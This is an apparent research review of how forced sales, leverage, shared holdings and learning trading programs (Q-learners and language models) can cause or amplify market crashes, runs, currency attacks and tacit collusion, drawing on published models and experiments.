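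Traders learn little about an asset from a sale forced by a margin call. A fund in trouble often wants to appear solvent, so it may delay selling, which gives predators time to sell first.

Whether helping is profitable also depends on how fast the price recovers. In the worked example it stayed at 90. Suppose instead that new buyers bring it back to 100 after each trade, before anyone can trade again. A predator that sells 5 units early at an average of 97.50 must later buy them back at an average of 102.50, and loses 25. It does better to buy 5 of the fund's 10 units as the fund sells. The price then falls only to 95, and the fund receives 975 instead of 950. The predator pays an average of 97.50 per unit and can then resell the units one at a time for 99.50 each, making a profit of 10.

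*Trade execution in illiquid markets* (Schöneborn, 2008) models a seller whose competitors can hold their positions for longer than it can. In what it calls elastic markets, where temporary price impact dominates, the competitors buy from the seller and sell later. In plastic markets, where permanent impact dominates, a few informed competitors prey on the seller, but if there are enough of them they buy instead, and the seller can raise more than it would have alone. A seller whose plans have leaked to a few competitors may therefore do best to announce them to the whole market.

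This contradicts Carlin and colleagues, who expect predation to be more common where temporary impact is high, because a truce saves less there. They also find that the traders' combined losses rise with the number of traders. Much of the disagreement comes from their assumption that predators must return to their original positions by the victim's deadline, and so cannot buy the victim's shares and wait for a recovery. Schöneborn's assumption that predators can hold shares past the deadline seems more realistic for a well-funded rival of a fund that has to meet a margin call by the evening, and less realistic for a trading firm that closes all its positions every day.

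Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2016), in *Liquidity, resiliency and market quality around predictable trades*, reach a similar conclusion about price recovery. In their model, if temporary price impact fades quickly, even a single large trader who knows of the sale raises the seller's proceeds, and competition among such traders raises them further. Records of a large fund's predictable trades are consistent with the model, but those trades were routine and nobody was in distress.

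Information about other people's orders can help in the same way. In a model by Cespa and Vives (2023), traders who can see order flow buy when others are selling. When they can't see it, they demand more liquidity as it becomes scarcer, which can make the shortage worse. Revealing a distressed fund's position to its lender is still dangerous, because information does most harm when only a few traders have it. Brunnermeier and Pedersen suggest that whatever a fund discloses should reach as many traders as possible.

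Predation is therefore most profitable when few traders know of a forced sale, those traders have little room to buy, and the price stays down long enough for them to buy back cheaply. Support is most profitable when many traders with spare money know of the sale and expect the price to recover soon. A large leveraged fund that fails in a general crisis is likely to face the conditions that favour predation, because other traders will also be short of money.

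### What a learning trader would need to observe

A program could learn to prey on forced sellers without any concept of distress. It would need a measurement that predicts further selling, such as sell orders that keep arriving at the same pace while the price falls. Public rules can also make a sale predictable. When a share leaves a stock index, index funds have to sell it, and Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite evidence that the price drops on the announcement, keeps falling until the removal, and then partly recovers. Ordinary order flow seems to contain usable clues too. *Do high frequency traders anticipate buying and selling pressure*, a study of a year of Nasdaq trades, found that fast traders trade ahead of other investors.

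The program must also be able to sell before it buys, and its reward must cover both the sale and the later purchase. If its programmer scores it on the next second's profit, it may learn to sell into a falling market but not when to buy back. To choose between preying on the forced seller and helping, it would need data on how prices moved after earlier forced sales.

Forced sales by large funds are rare, so they are hard to learn from in live trading. Recorded prices offer more examples, and a program may learn predation from them surprisingly well. In a replay of the fund's lone sale, the price goes from 100 to 90 whatever the program does. A program that sells 5 units at the start and buys them back at the end earns 50, as in the worked example, because the profit comes from the fund's price impact, which the recording includes. But a program cannot learn from a replay how to cause a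 margin call, since the recorded traders do not react to it. To learn that, it would need a live market or a simulation that responds to its trades, like those in which speculators have learned to create bubbles.

Trading programs would find it harder to learn restraint than predation. The large traders in Carlin and colleagues' model know one another and can see who stops cooperating. On an anonymous exchange, as Schöneborn points out, a trader may see every transaction and still not know which rivals took part. A program there could learn that exploiting forced sales is profitable but would have trouble learning which traders to spare. Anonymity therefore removes the protection that restraint gives the victim, but it also helps the victim by making it harder for several predatory programs to learn to wait for one another.

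## Agent-based models of crowding, leverage and market crashes

The theories of joint selling and predation can be solved exactly because they assume few or nearly identical traders. Real traders differ, and averaging them can hide the risk of a crash. Suppose five funds have no debt and buy when the price falls, while five others have reached their leverage limits and have to sell. If their orders cancel out, a representative trader with the average behaviour of all ten would do nothing. But once the five buyers have spent their cash, only sellers are left, and the next small fall can become a large one. An agent-based model represents each of the ten funds separately, with its own rules and balance sheet.

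Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, argue that the crisis of 2007–2009 exposed how poorly mainstream macroeconomic models handle systemic risk in banking. Agent-based models can reproduce statistical regularities of real prices, known as stylised facts, that mainstream models can't easily produce. These include fat tails, where extreme price moves are far more common than in a normal distribution, and clustered volatility, where large moves tend to follow large moves. However, researchers have to choose many more parameters than in mainstream models and repeat each simulation many times, because every run depends partly on chance.

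### Too many traders, too few strategies

The simplest model of interacting learners is the minority game, which Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced in 1997. Yeung and Zhang (2008) set out the rules in *Minority Games*. In each round, an odd number of traders choose whether to buy or sell, and those on the less popular side win. Everyone sees which side won the last few rounds. Each trader holds a few randomly drawn tables, each of which prescribes "buy" or "sell" for every possible sequence of those results. After each round, the trader adds a point to every table that would have picked the winning side and deducts one from the others. In the next round, the trader follows its highest-scoring table.

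If the traders remember three rounds, there are eight possible histories and 256 possible tables. Each table differs from 36 others in only one or two of its eight rows, so a hundred traders who choose among them will often end up preferring similar ones. They then buy or sell together and lose because they are in the majority.

Volatility in the Minority Game is the variance of the gap between the number of buyers and the number of sellers. Hart's *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game* explains it by how far "anticrowds" cancel out crowds, where a crowd is a group of traders using the same strategy and its anticrowd uses the opposite one. If 101 traders all tossed coins, the typical gap would be √101, or about 10. If 30 of them used the same strategy and the other 71 tossed coins, it would be about 31. If another 30 used the opposite strategy, the two groups would cancel out, and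 the remaining 41 coin-tossers would leave a gap of about 6.

In 1999, Robert Savit and colleagues discovered that the outcome depends on one control ratio, the number of possible histories divided by the number of traders:

2ᴹ / N

M is the number of rounds that traders remember and N is the number of traders. If each trader holds two tables, volatility is lowest when the ratio 2^M/N is about 0.34 (0.3374 according to *Econophysics* (2009), a review of such models). Traders do worse than coin-tossers when the ratio falls below about 0.2, according to *Self-organization, resources and strategies in a minority game*. With 101 traders, a memory of five rounds gives a ratio of 0.32, which is close to the ratio with the lowest volatility. A memory of three rounds gives 0.08, so the traders would do better to toss coins.

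Adding traders who bring no new information therefore makes the game less stable. With a memory of three rounds, the ratio falls below 0.2 once there are more than 40 traders.

Yeung and Zhang report Andrea Cavagna's finding that volatility hardly changes if a random string replaces the real shared history, provided that every trader receives the same string. The crowding therefore comes from reacting to a common signal, even a meaningless one. This supports the worry that trading firms could synchronise their programs by buying data from the same vendors, though the game differs greatly from a real market. In the basic version, traders have no debts and must trade in every round. Some later versions let traders sit out, and these produce fat tails and clustered volatility.

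### Money moving between strategies

In a model that Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi published in 1999, traders choose between two recognisable strategies rather than among random tables, as they do in the minority game. Value investors buy when the price is below their estimate of what the asset is worth. Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) describes how models of this type typically work. Investors move their money to whichever strategy has recently been more successful. When trend following attracts a lot of money, price moves reinforce themselves and volatility surges, and when the money moves back to value investing, the market calms down.

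Trend following is a form of herding, because traders follow the crowd's latest move instead of their own information about value. Thurner and colleagues doubt that switching between strategies can explain the fat tails in price moves over a few minutes, since real investors are unlikely to switch that quickly. This objection is much weaker for learning programs, which could switch within minutes.

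Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, treat a similar mixture of strategies as species, with the money invested in each strategy as its population size. Their market has one stock and one bond, and each time step lasts about a day. Value investors estimate the stock's worth from its dividends and can borrow heavily. Trend followers extrapolate the latest price change, and noise traders buy and sell largely at random. Each strategy's rule stays fixed, but a profitable strategy has more money to trade with the next day.

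Each strategy earns less as more money follows it. The three strategies earn the same return, about 2 per cent a year, when noise traders have roughly 43 per cent of the money, value investors 34 per cent and trend followers 23 per cent. Near that point, a one-percentage-point increase in trend followers' share lowers their annual return by about 0.19 percentage points. The same increase lowers value investors' return by about 0.11 points and noise traders' by less than 0.01.

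How money is divided among the three groups of traders largely determines how volatile the market is. In a simulated run of 200 years, the groups' wealth explained 79 per cent of the variation in volatility. Prices were steadier when value investors had more money and more volatile when trend followers did. The worst episodes came when value investors suddenly lost money while trend followers were still rich. Examining each trading rule separately would have shown no change before these episodes, because only the amounts of money behind the rules had changed.

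Competition corrects such imbalances very slowly. Investors compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility. Scholl and colleagues calculate the time needed to detect a real advantage as

(s / ΔS)² years

where ΔS is the difference in annual Sharpe ratios and s is the required confidence in standard deviations. Detecting an advantage of 0.1 with s equal to 2 takes 400 years. An advantage of 1 takes only four, but strategies that much better than their rivals are rare. A program that switches to whatever has earned most over the past month is therefore mostly responding to luck. If many programs see the same lucky month, they will all move into the same strategy.

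### Leverage limits

Thurner and colleagues show that a market can have extreme price falls without trend followers. Their model has noise traders and ten value-investing funds. The funds agree on what the asset is worth and buy more of it the further the price drops below that value. They differ only in how aggressively they buy. They can borrow from a bank, up to a leverage limit.

A looser leverage limit postpones a fund's forced sales but makes them larger. Suppose an asset is worth $1, and a fund holds a position worth ten times its wealth for every dollar of underpricing. With a leverage limit of 2, the fund keeps buying until the price falls to 80 cents, then must sell as the price falls further. With a limit of 3, it can keep buying until 70 cents, but must then sell about four times as many shares for each further cent the price drops.

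When the funds couldn't borrow, they made prices slightly steadier than noise traders alone did, and price changes stayed close to a normal distribution. With a leverage limit of 10, most price changes became smaller, but extreme falls became much more common. All the largest falls happened when at least one fund was at its limit. In the crashes that Thurner and colleagues examined, the change in noise traders' demand that set off the fall was no larger than on many quiet days.

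To measure the tail, they fit a power law, in which the chance of a fall larger than R is proportional to

R^(−γ)

Extreme falls are more common when γ is smaller. If γ is 3, a typical value for American shares, a fall twice as large is eight times as rare. In a normal distribution, a fall of six standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of three. In the model, γ drops steadily as the leverage limit rises, passes 3 when the limit is about 7.5, and levels off at about 2.5 when the limit is about 10.

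Competition pushes leverage up. When nine funds had a leverage limit of 3 and the tenth had a higher limit, the tenth earned more and attracted more investors. In the main simulations, the most aggressive funds grew fastest during calm periods, so average leverage rose until a crash wiped out most of those funds. Investors who judged funds by recent returns therefore moved their money into the ones most likely to fail.

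Thurner and colleagues also tested a seemingly more careful rule, under which banks lower the leverage limit when recent volatility has been high. The adjusted limit was never higher than the fixed limit it replaced, yet more funds defaulted when the maximum leverage was between 7 and 15. All the banks tightened at once, which forced all the funds to sell together into a market that was already falling.

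The damage depends on the sales rather than the losses. If a failing fund handed its shares to the bank and the bank kept them, the feedback would stop. Thurner and colleagues say this happened with two hedge funds run by Bear Stearns. The funds' lender gave up trying to sell the assets because there were so few buyers.

A more recent model gives partly different results on leverage. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) simulates a limit order book and varies leverage separately from the anchor, the pull of prices towards an estimate of value. With a weak anchor, raising leverage from 0 to 8 and then to 12 lowered the tail exponent from 6.5 to 3.3 and then to 2.3. A lower exponent means fatter tails, so this supports the finding by Thurner and colleagues that leverage causes them. But leverage had almost no effect on how strongly volatility clustered, while weakening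 the anchor roughly doubled the clustering even when nobody borrowed. Limits on borrowing might therefore reduce the number of extreme falls without shortening turbulent periods.

### How failures spread through shared holdings

Funds hurt by another fund's forced sale may sell other assets, which hurts funds that share no holdings with the original seller. Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues (2012) examine when such a chain reaction dies out and when it spreads through the whole system in *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios*.

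The simulations have 10,000 banks and 10,000 assets, where a "bank" is any leveraged investor. Each bank divides its investments equally among a random selection of assets. It has leverage of 20, so it fails if its investments lose more than 5 per cent. A bank holds its investments until it fails, then sells them all at once. Selling a tenth of an asset's shares lowers its price by 10 per cent.

The simulation begins when one randomly chosen asset falls 35 per cent. A bank that holds six equally sized assets, including that one, loses 5.8 per cent and fails, while a bank with eight loses 4.4 per cent and survives. The failed banks sell their other assets, which lowers the prices of those assets, and any other bank that holds them also fails if its losses are large enough.

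Contagion becomes global when each bank failure causes more than one further failure on average. A single failure can then bring down a sizeable fraction of the banks, however many there are, whereas below that threshold a cascade soon dies out.

Diversification has two opposite effects on this average. If banks hold very few assets, their portfolios hardly overlap and failures stay local. If they hold many, a fall in one asset's price cannot bankrupt them, and each owns too small a share of any asset to move its price much. Global cascades happen only between these extremes, in a range that Caccioli and colleagues call the contagion window. Near the upper end of this range the system is "robust yet fragile", because cascades are very rare but destroy almost every bank when they happen.

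Having more banks for each asset can make failures more or less likely to spread. If portfolios barely overlap, extra banks connect them, so failures spread more easily. If portfolios are already well diversified, extra banks leave each bank with a smaller share of every asset, so its failure moves prices less.

The window widens as leverage rises and disappears when leverage is below about 12, at any level of diversification or crowding. This threshold depends on the assumed price impact. It also comes from an approximate calculation that makes the system look somewhat more stable than it is, because it ignores cases in which two failures together cause a bank to fail when it would have survived either one alone. The threshold therefore shouldn't be taken as a safe limit for real markets.

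The assumption that banks sell only when they fail also overstates stability. A margin call usually forces a fund to sell much earlier. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025), a review of such models, describes a version in which banks respond to losses by selling part of their portfolios to reduce their risk. This makes each bank safer, but its sales start to affect others while it is still solvent.

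### How a flash crash spreads between assets

Caccioli and colleagues use a fixed formula for price impact, as did, in some form, all twelve earlier studies of shared holdings that Paulin and colleagues surveyed. Such formulas ignore the fact that buyers withdraw their orders in a real crash. Paulin and colleagues therefore gave each asset its own simulated order book, so that price impact emerged from the orders in it.

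The traders in each order book are based on records of the Flash Crash of 2010. Small traders place orders at random around the current price. Market makers and high-frequency traders hold only small positions. Buyers who think the asset is cheap stop placing orders if the price moves too far within a minute. None of these traders can learn or forecast. A forced seller sends market orders, each limited to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, reportedly the rule a large seller used on the day of the crash. This limit creates its own feedback, because the seller's orders add to the volume and so allow larger orders in the next minute.

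Paulin and colleagues first tested one asset and counted a fall of 5 per cent within five minutes as a flash crash. Larger orders and shorter gaps between them made a crash more likely. For any gap, there was an order size below which crashes almost never happened. Two sellers who each send an order every ten seconds have the same effect as one who sends an order every five. Two sellers could therefore cause a crash together even if each chose a pace that would be safe for a lone seller.

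They then connected 50 assets through 50 leveraged funds. Each fund starts fully invested and trades only when it receives a margin call, selling some of every asset it owns until its leverage is back within its limit. The simulation covers about 80 minutes of trading. About 17 minutes in, once the market has had time to settle, a forced sale begins that is large enough to cause a flash crash in one asset.

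As leverage rises, the system changes abruptly from a stable region, where almost no funds default, to an unstable one, where almost all of them do. Larger funds make a collapse more likely, because each has more to sell. The change occurs at quite modest leverage. In the high-leverage case, a fund borrows $3 for every $1 of its own, a leverage of 4 as this report measures it, far below the 20 that Caccioli and colleagues assume for banks.

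Flash crashes spread in the model by Paulin and colleagues mainly because the lender tolerates very small losses before making a margin call. In the high-leverage case, it makes a call as soon as the ratio of debt to the fund's own money rises by 1 per cent, which takes a fall of only 0.25 per cent in the value of the portfolio. If a fund holds 25 assets in equal amounts, a fall of about 6 per cent in one of them is enough. When the lender tolerated a rise of 3 per cent, which corresponds to a portfolio loss of about 0.7 per cent, flash crashes almost stopped spreading. Paulin and colleagues had no data on real lenders' tolerance, so their model is better evidence that tolerance matters than of how close real markets are to collapse.

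The effect of diversification depends on leverage. With low leverage, no cascades occurred when funds held at least three quarters of the assets. With high leverage, spreading money over more assets made things worse, because a distressed fund then sold in more markets at once.

More surprisingly, crowding made collapses less likely when leverage was high. Funds that put their largest investments into the same few assets held little of the others, so a crash that began in one of those others was less likely to trigger margin calls. When Paulin and colleagues made every fund invest equally in all its assets, the benefit disappeared. With low or moderate leverage, crowded portfolios were more dangerous. A count of the assets two funds share can therefore be misleading if it ignores how much each has invested in them.

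### When learning never settles

Most of these models combine adaptive money flows or forced sales with fixed trading rules. Allowing the traders to learn might not lead them to avoid disasters and settle into stable behaviour. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, find that learners in complicated games often never settle.

Two players, Alice and Bob, each have 50 possible moves. A random table sets what each earns for every combination. Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it after each step:

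new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current strategy

The player then chooses each move with probability proportional to e^(βQ). A smaller α means a longer memory, and a larger β means a stronger preference for high-scoring moves.

Suppose one of Alice's moves always earns one point more than another. The gap between their scores grows until it reaches 1/α. If α and β are both 0.01, the gap reaches 100, and Alice plays the better move about 2.7 times as often as the other. If α is 0.001 and β is unchanged, the gap reaches 1,000, and she plays it about 22,000 times as often. A long memory therefore makes Alice play the better move almost exclusively, even though its advantage is modest. Bob adapts to this, the move stops working, and Alice's scores slowly shift to favour another.

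The players' strategies tended to settle when their memories were short and one player's gain was close to the other's loss. With long memories and unrelated payoffs, their strategies usually cycled or changed chaotically. In the most chaotic games, a player might use a move heavily for a while and then almost never. The players' payoffs also had quiet periods and bursts of large changes, much like the clustered volatility of market prices, though the game had no news, debt or prices.

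Galla and Farmer suggest that clustered volatility may result simply from players learning complicated games. They also conjecture that some games are so hard that no learning method would settle. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends the analysis and finds that unsettled behaviour becomes more likely as the number of players grows. Financial markets have many players and an enormous number of possible moves, so they are reasonable candidates for this behaviour.

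Clustered volatility in real prices is weak evidence of unsettled learning, though, because leverage limits and switching between strategies can also produce it. The result still matters for testing, because if a group of learning programs never settles, a firm that tests its program against today's rivals will learn little about how the program will behave against the same rivals in a few months.

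### Which behaviours the models contain

In the models of leverage and shared holdings, rules that protect one fund can endanger many funds that use them together. The change from stability to collapse can also be abrupt, so the size of the first shock is a poor guide to the size of the crash. In several models, the same traders steady prices in ordinary times and amplify falls once they run out of money or reach a limit. The models are not fully independent evidence for these findings, because the complexity researcher J. Doyne Farmer co-authored four of the seven in the table.

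| Model | Joint behaviour | Do the traders learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Minority game | Synchronisation through a shared signal | Yes, by scoring their tables |
| Lux and Marchesi | Herding through trend following | Yes, by switching strategy |
| Thurner and colleagues | Synchronised selling at leverage limits | No |
| Caccioli and colleagues | Forced sales that spread through shared assets | No |
| Scholl and colleagues | Herding by trend followers | No, but profitable strategies gain money |
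| Paulin and colleagues | Synchronised selling after margin calls | No |
| Galla and Farmer | None, because there is no market | Yes |

Together, these models make it plausible that learning programs could cause a leveraged crash, but none of them simulates one, because none includes both learning traders and forced sales.

None of the seven models includes predatory trading. In the model by Scholl and colleagues, trend followers exploit patterns that value investors leave in prices, but no trader tries to profit from another's forced sale. The paper calls this relationship "predator-prey" because trend followers earn more when value investors have more money, while value investors earn less when trend followers have more. In the model by Thurner and colleagues, funds assume that their own orders don't affect the price, and they never bet on a price fall. Caccioli and colleagues' banks trade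 only after they fail. Paulin and colleagues' funds trade only when in distress and cannot sell borrowed shares, and none of the other traders forecasts a forced sale.

Leaving predators out probably makes some crashes look too mild, since Brunnermeier and Pedersen showed that predators can push the price below where the forced sale alone would take it. These models also leave out traders who recognise a forced sale and may buy from the distressed fund instead, which could make some crashes look too severe.

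A simulated trader can be hostile without engaging in predatory trading. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) trained a market-making program whose only reward was its rival's losses. It competed aggressively for orders and narrowed the spread, which made trading cheaper for everyone else. In that simulation, trades don't move the market price and nobody borrows, so the program had no forced sale to exploit.

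## Experiments with reinforcement-learning traders

Reinforcement-learning traders learn for themselves when selling is profitable, unlike the funds in most agent-based models. Most experiments on how these traders affect financial stability use Q-learning, which is simple enough to follow by hand.

### One step of Q-learning

A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of what each action is worth in each situation. With three market conditions and a choice between buying, holding and selling, the table has nine entries. After each action, the program updates the entry for that action:

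new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α is the weight on the newest result, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the program's estimate for selling in a falling market is 5. It sells and earns 2. The market then turns calm, and the best action there has an estimate of 10. The newest result is 2 + 0.9 × 10, or 11, so the estimate for selling in a falling market rises to (1 − 0.1) × 5 + 0.1 × 11, or 5.6.

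The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random in case another is better. It does this less often as training goes on. A Q-learner updates only its estimate for the action it took, whereas the players in Galla and Farmer's games updated the score of every move after each round. A Q-learner can therefore continue to underestimate an action it has stopped taking.

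### Runs on a mutual fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, gave Q-learning programs shares in a simulated mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty of them never sell, and the other 30 decide at the same moment whether to redeem their shares or stay. Redeeming pays 1. The fund's assets are illiquid, so it has to give up assets worth 1.25 to raise that 1. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

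2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

The strength of the economy, θ, ranges from 0.4 to 1. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody else redeems, 1 when 20 others do, and 0.79 when all 29 others do. Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is better when θ is above about 0.77, even if everyone else redeems. Between these values, either a full run or no run is possible in theory.

The programs trained for 500,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.1, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times. Each round was a separate game, so the term for future rewards dropped out of the formula. The programs consistently learned to redeem together when θ was below about 0.558 and to stay invested together when it was above that.

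That is the cut-off for an investor who expects each of the others to be equally likely to stay or withdraw. This is probably because the programs choose at random early in training, so each first learns what staying is worth when the others act randomly. The result is fairly reassuring, because the programs avoided a run over most of the range in which one could happen.

The programs did much worse when the fund could default. In this version, θ is the probability that the fund's investments pay off. If they don't, investors who stayed get nothing. Average returns are the same as before, so investors who care only about the average should not change their behaviour. But the programs redeemed when θ was below about 0.85. Just below that point, they would have earned about 1.7 on average if they had all stayed, but they redeemed and received 1.

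### The hot stove effect

Anand and colleagues attribute the excessive redemptions to the "hot stove effect". Jerker Denrell and James March named it in 2001 after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. If θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying pays 2 in four out of five rounds and nothing in the other, an average of 1.6. A program may learn this value correctly and then have a run of bad luck.

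| Event | Program's estimate for staying |
|---|---|
| Before any default | 1.60 |
| First default | 1.44 |
| Second default | 1.30 |
| Third default | 1.17 |
| Fourth default | 1.05 |
| Fifth default | 0.94 |

After the fifth default, the program's estimate for staying is 0.94, less than the 1 that redeeming always pays, so it redeems. It then no longer observes what staying would have paid, so the estimate remains at 0.94. Only a random exploratory choice can correct it, and these are very rare late in training. If the program instead overrates staying, it continues to stay, and the payoffs it observes soon correct the estimate.

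The probability of five defaults in a row is about 1 in 3,000, but the programs play so many rounds that most will eventually encounter such a streak. Each program that leaves also reduces the payoff of those that remain, so the last ones to stay are the easiest to drive out. Once the other 29 have redeemed, staying is worth only about 1.05 on average, and a single default is enough to push the remaining program's estimate below 1.

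One experiment tested this explanation by changing how much investors lose in a default. When investors recovered 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the programs stopped redeeming at a θ about 20 percentage points lower and no longer redeemed when staying was certain to be better. This is good evidence that occasional large losses cause the problem.

Making redemption risky as well did not help. In another version, all 50 investors could redeem, but the fund had enough cash for only 40. The programs then redeemed up to a θ of about 0.95. When the cash ran out, investors who had stayed lost everything, whereas those who had tried to redeem lost only if they were late in the queue.

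Small differences in information made the programs act less uniformly. When each program received its own noisy signal of θ and the fund could not default, some redeemed while others stayed, although they still redeemed more than theory predicts.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the learning rate. With α at 0.1, the last ten results carry 65 per cent of the weight in an estimate, even after hundreds of thousands of rounds. In a test with θ at 0.8, the slowest learners were still staying when training ended. Anand and colleagues think slower learning only postpones the run. They accept that continued exploration would make the estimates more accurate, but consider it unrealistic because training is costly. That argument is weaker for a firm that trains its programs in a simulator, where a bad decision loses no money. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learners that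 rely on recent results and stop exploring than about learning traders in general.

### Language models in the same fund

The same study replaced the Q-learners with 30 copies of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each copy received identical instructions, including the payoff formula, and made a single decision. The researchers ran the test three times for each value of θ.

Default risk made almost no difference to the language models, because they calculated the average return and compared it with 1. They also agreed when one choice was clearly better, but disagreed when either a run or no run was possible.

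With θ at 0.55, for example, staying pays as long as no more than 13 others redeem. Some copies expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everyone, and stayed. Others redeemed because they expected the rest to play safe, gave each of them an even chance of redeeming, or prepared for the worst. The copies calculated the tipping point almost correctly, putting it at 13.6 redemptions on average when the correct figure is 13.3, and disagreed only about what the other copies would do.

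This disagreement disappeared when each copy received a slightly different, noisy private signal. All 30 then followed the rule of redeeming if their signal fell below a cut-off, as the theory of global games predicts. Fourteen stayed and sixteen redeemed because their signals differed.

Anand and colleagues argue that the disagreement in the first test shows that the models were reasoning about the problem and not just repeating a known solution. In the second test, however, some copies explicitly identified the problem as a global game, which suggests that they may have been recalling a known solution. The models might do worse with a real fund, which has no stated payoff formula, although they gave similar results when the instructions were written as a story without equations.

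Another version kept the formula but removed all mention of a fund, and fewer copies redeemed. The researchers suspect that references to money trigger caution that the model learned during training on human feedback. If so, slightly rewording an investment app's instructions could shift all its users' decisions in the same direction.

### Attacks on a currency

Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, had Q-learning programs play a currency-attack game. Speculators sell a currency that a government is trying to hold at a fixed exchange rate, and they profit only if enough of them attack to make the government give up. The safe action is to do nothing, whereas in the mutual fund it is to leave. Because the outcome depends partly on chance, Yang trained the programs in 1,000 separate sessions for each version of the game.

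The programs could learn to attack together even when they had no information about the payoff from an attack. People seem more hesitant. Yang cites an experiment by Kim and Palfrey in which human players who knew the payoff coordinated on an attack only 12 per cent of the time.

In other versions, each program received a private signal of the payoff. When the signals were poor, the programs attacked more readily than people do but less readily than would have been most profitable. When the signals were accurate, they sometimes attacked too readily and lost money on average. Yang's explanation is that a Q-value averages results from past rounds, when the other programs behaved differently, so it can be a biased estimate of what an attack would earn now.

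Better private information still made attacks less likely, because the programs learned to wait for a stronger signal. Public information also made attacks rarer, especially when the programs were otherwise very uncertain, but it made the timing of attacks harder to predict. Some programs learned to attack in response to irrelevant news. In the minority game, a shared random string produced crowding in much the same way.

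Programs with a lower learning rate attacked more often, whereas in the mutual fund slow learners were the least likely to cause a run. The same tendency explains both results, because a few bad outcomes are less likely to put a slow learner off a risky action. The risky action is staying in the mutual fund but attacking in the currency game, so slow learning protects the fund and endangers the exchange rate. A regulator therefore could not make both markets safer by requiring a particular learning rate.

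Anand and colleagues note that Yang's game has only two attackers, who can coordinate much more easily than a large crowd. Yang suggests that crises caused by AI have been rare because extensive training is expensive, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Speculators who learn to hold back

When Q-learning programs join a run on a fund, they all end up worse off. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "lose-lose" outcome and contrasts it with collusion, in which all the coordinating programs gain. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found collusion among programs that trade on private information.

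The simulated market contains a market maker, noise traders, long-term investors who don't react to information, and a few speculators who receive news about an asset's value. The speculators have to trade cautiously, because large orders reveal what they know. Suppose a share costs 100 and two speculators know that it is worth 112. Each share either of them buys raises the price by 1, and both pay the final price.

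| Units each speculator buys | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 108 | 16 |
| 3 | 106 | 18 |

If the speculators compete, each buys 4, because neither can gain by changing its order alone. Both would earn more if each bought 3, but either could then gain by buying more. If one bought 4.5 while the other bought 3, it would earn 20.25 and the other would earn 13.50.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs that couldn't communicate. The programs still learned to trade less than competing speculators would, and earned more as a result. They did so in two ways, depending on how strongly noise traders moved the price.

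When there was little noise, a speculator that cheated moved the price far enough to reveal that it had cheated. The programs learned a price-trigger strategy, in which they traded lightly until the price crossed a threshold and then traded aggressively for a while. Each program's objective included the discounted value of its future profits, so it could learn that holding back now would raise its profits later. In the example, cheating earns an extra 2.25 once, but each round of renewed competition costs 2, so two rounds are enough to deter a program that gives later profits nearly full weight.

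When noise was high, the price no longer revealed who had cheated, but the programs still traded lightly. They had tried aggressive trading, got some bad results and stopped. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. It is essentially the hot stove effect, but here the risky action is heavy trading, and the programs profit when all of them avoid it. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls the price-trigger strategy "artificial intelligence" and over-pruning "artificial stupidity". At moderate noise, neither mechanism worked, and the programs did not collude.

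Collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. A later forced sale would therefore move the price further, and other traders would find it harder to tell whether the lower price was justified. This link between collusion and fragility is indirect, and the experiment does not test it because it includes no forced sale.

### Speculators who plan

The speculators in that experiment earned more by trading less. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) describes further work with Goldstein and Ji in which speculators learned to create bubbles. The market in this work also contains trend followers, as well as arbitrageurs with limited capital who trade against mispricing.

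To see where the profit comes from, suppose a share is worth 100 and its price moves by 1 for each unit traded. After the speculators trade, trend followers trade the same number of units in the same direction.

| Step | Price | Speculators' cash |
|---|---|---|
| Speculators buy 4 | 100 to 104 | Pay 408 |
| Trend followers buy 4 | 104 to 108 | |
| Speculators sell 4 | 108 to 104 | Receive 424 |
| Trend followers sell 4 | 104 to 100 | |

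The speculators gain 16 and the trend followers lose 16. By the end, the price is back at 100, and the share's value has not changed.

A program that judged the first purchase by its immediate result would never make it, because it would have paid an average of 102 for shares worth 100. The purchase is profitable only if trend followers push the price up and the speculators then sell in time. A basic Q-learning program could in principle learn this, because its formula passes the value of later rewards back to earlier actions. But it would have to find the right sequence by chance many times, while its partner was doing the same. A planning program can find the sequence far more easily because it estimates how its trades will affect later prices and what it could then earn. Goldstein calls the basic method reactive Q-learning and the planning version coupled Q-learning.

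Even speculators who can plan face two obstacles. The first is that each wants to sell before the others once the bubble has formed. If two speculators hold 2 units each and the price is 108, the first to sell gets an average of 107 and the second only 105. A speculator who expects the other to sell early may not want to buy at all. Dou calls this problem time inconsistency. The second is that speculators find it hard to punish one another for abandoning the plan if no large bubble has formed.

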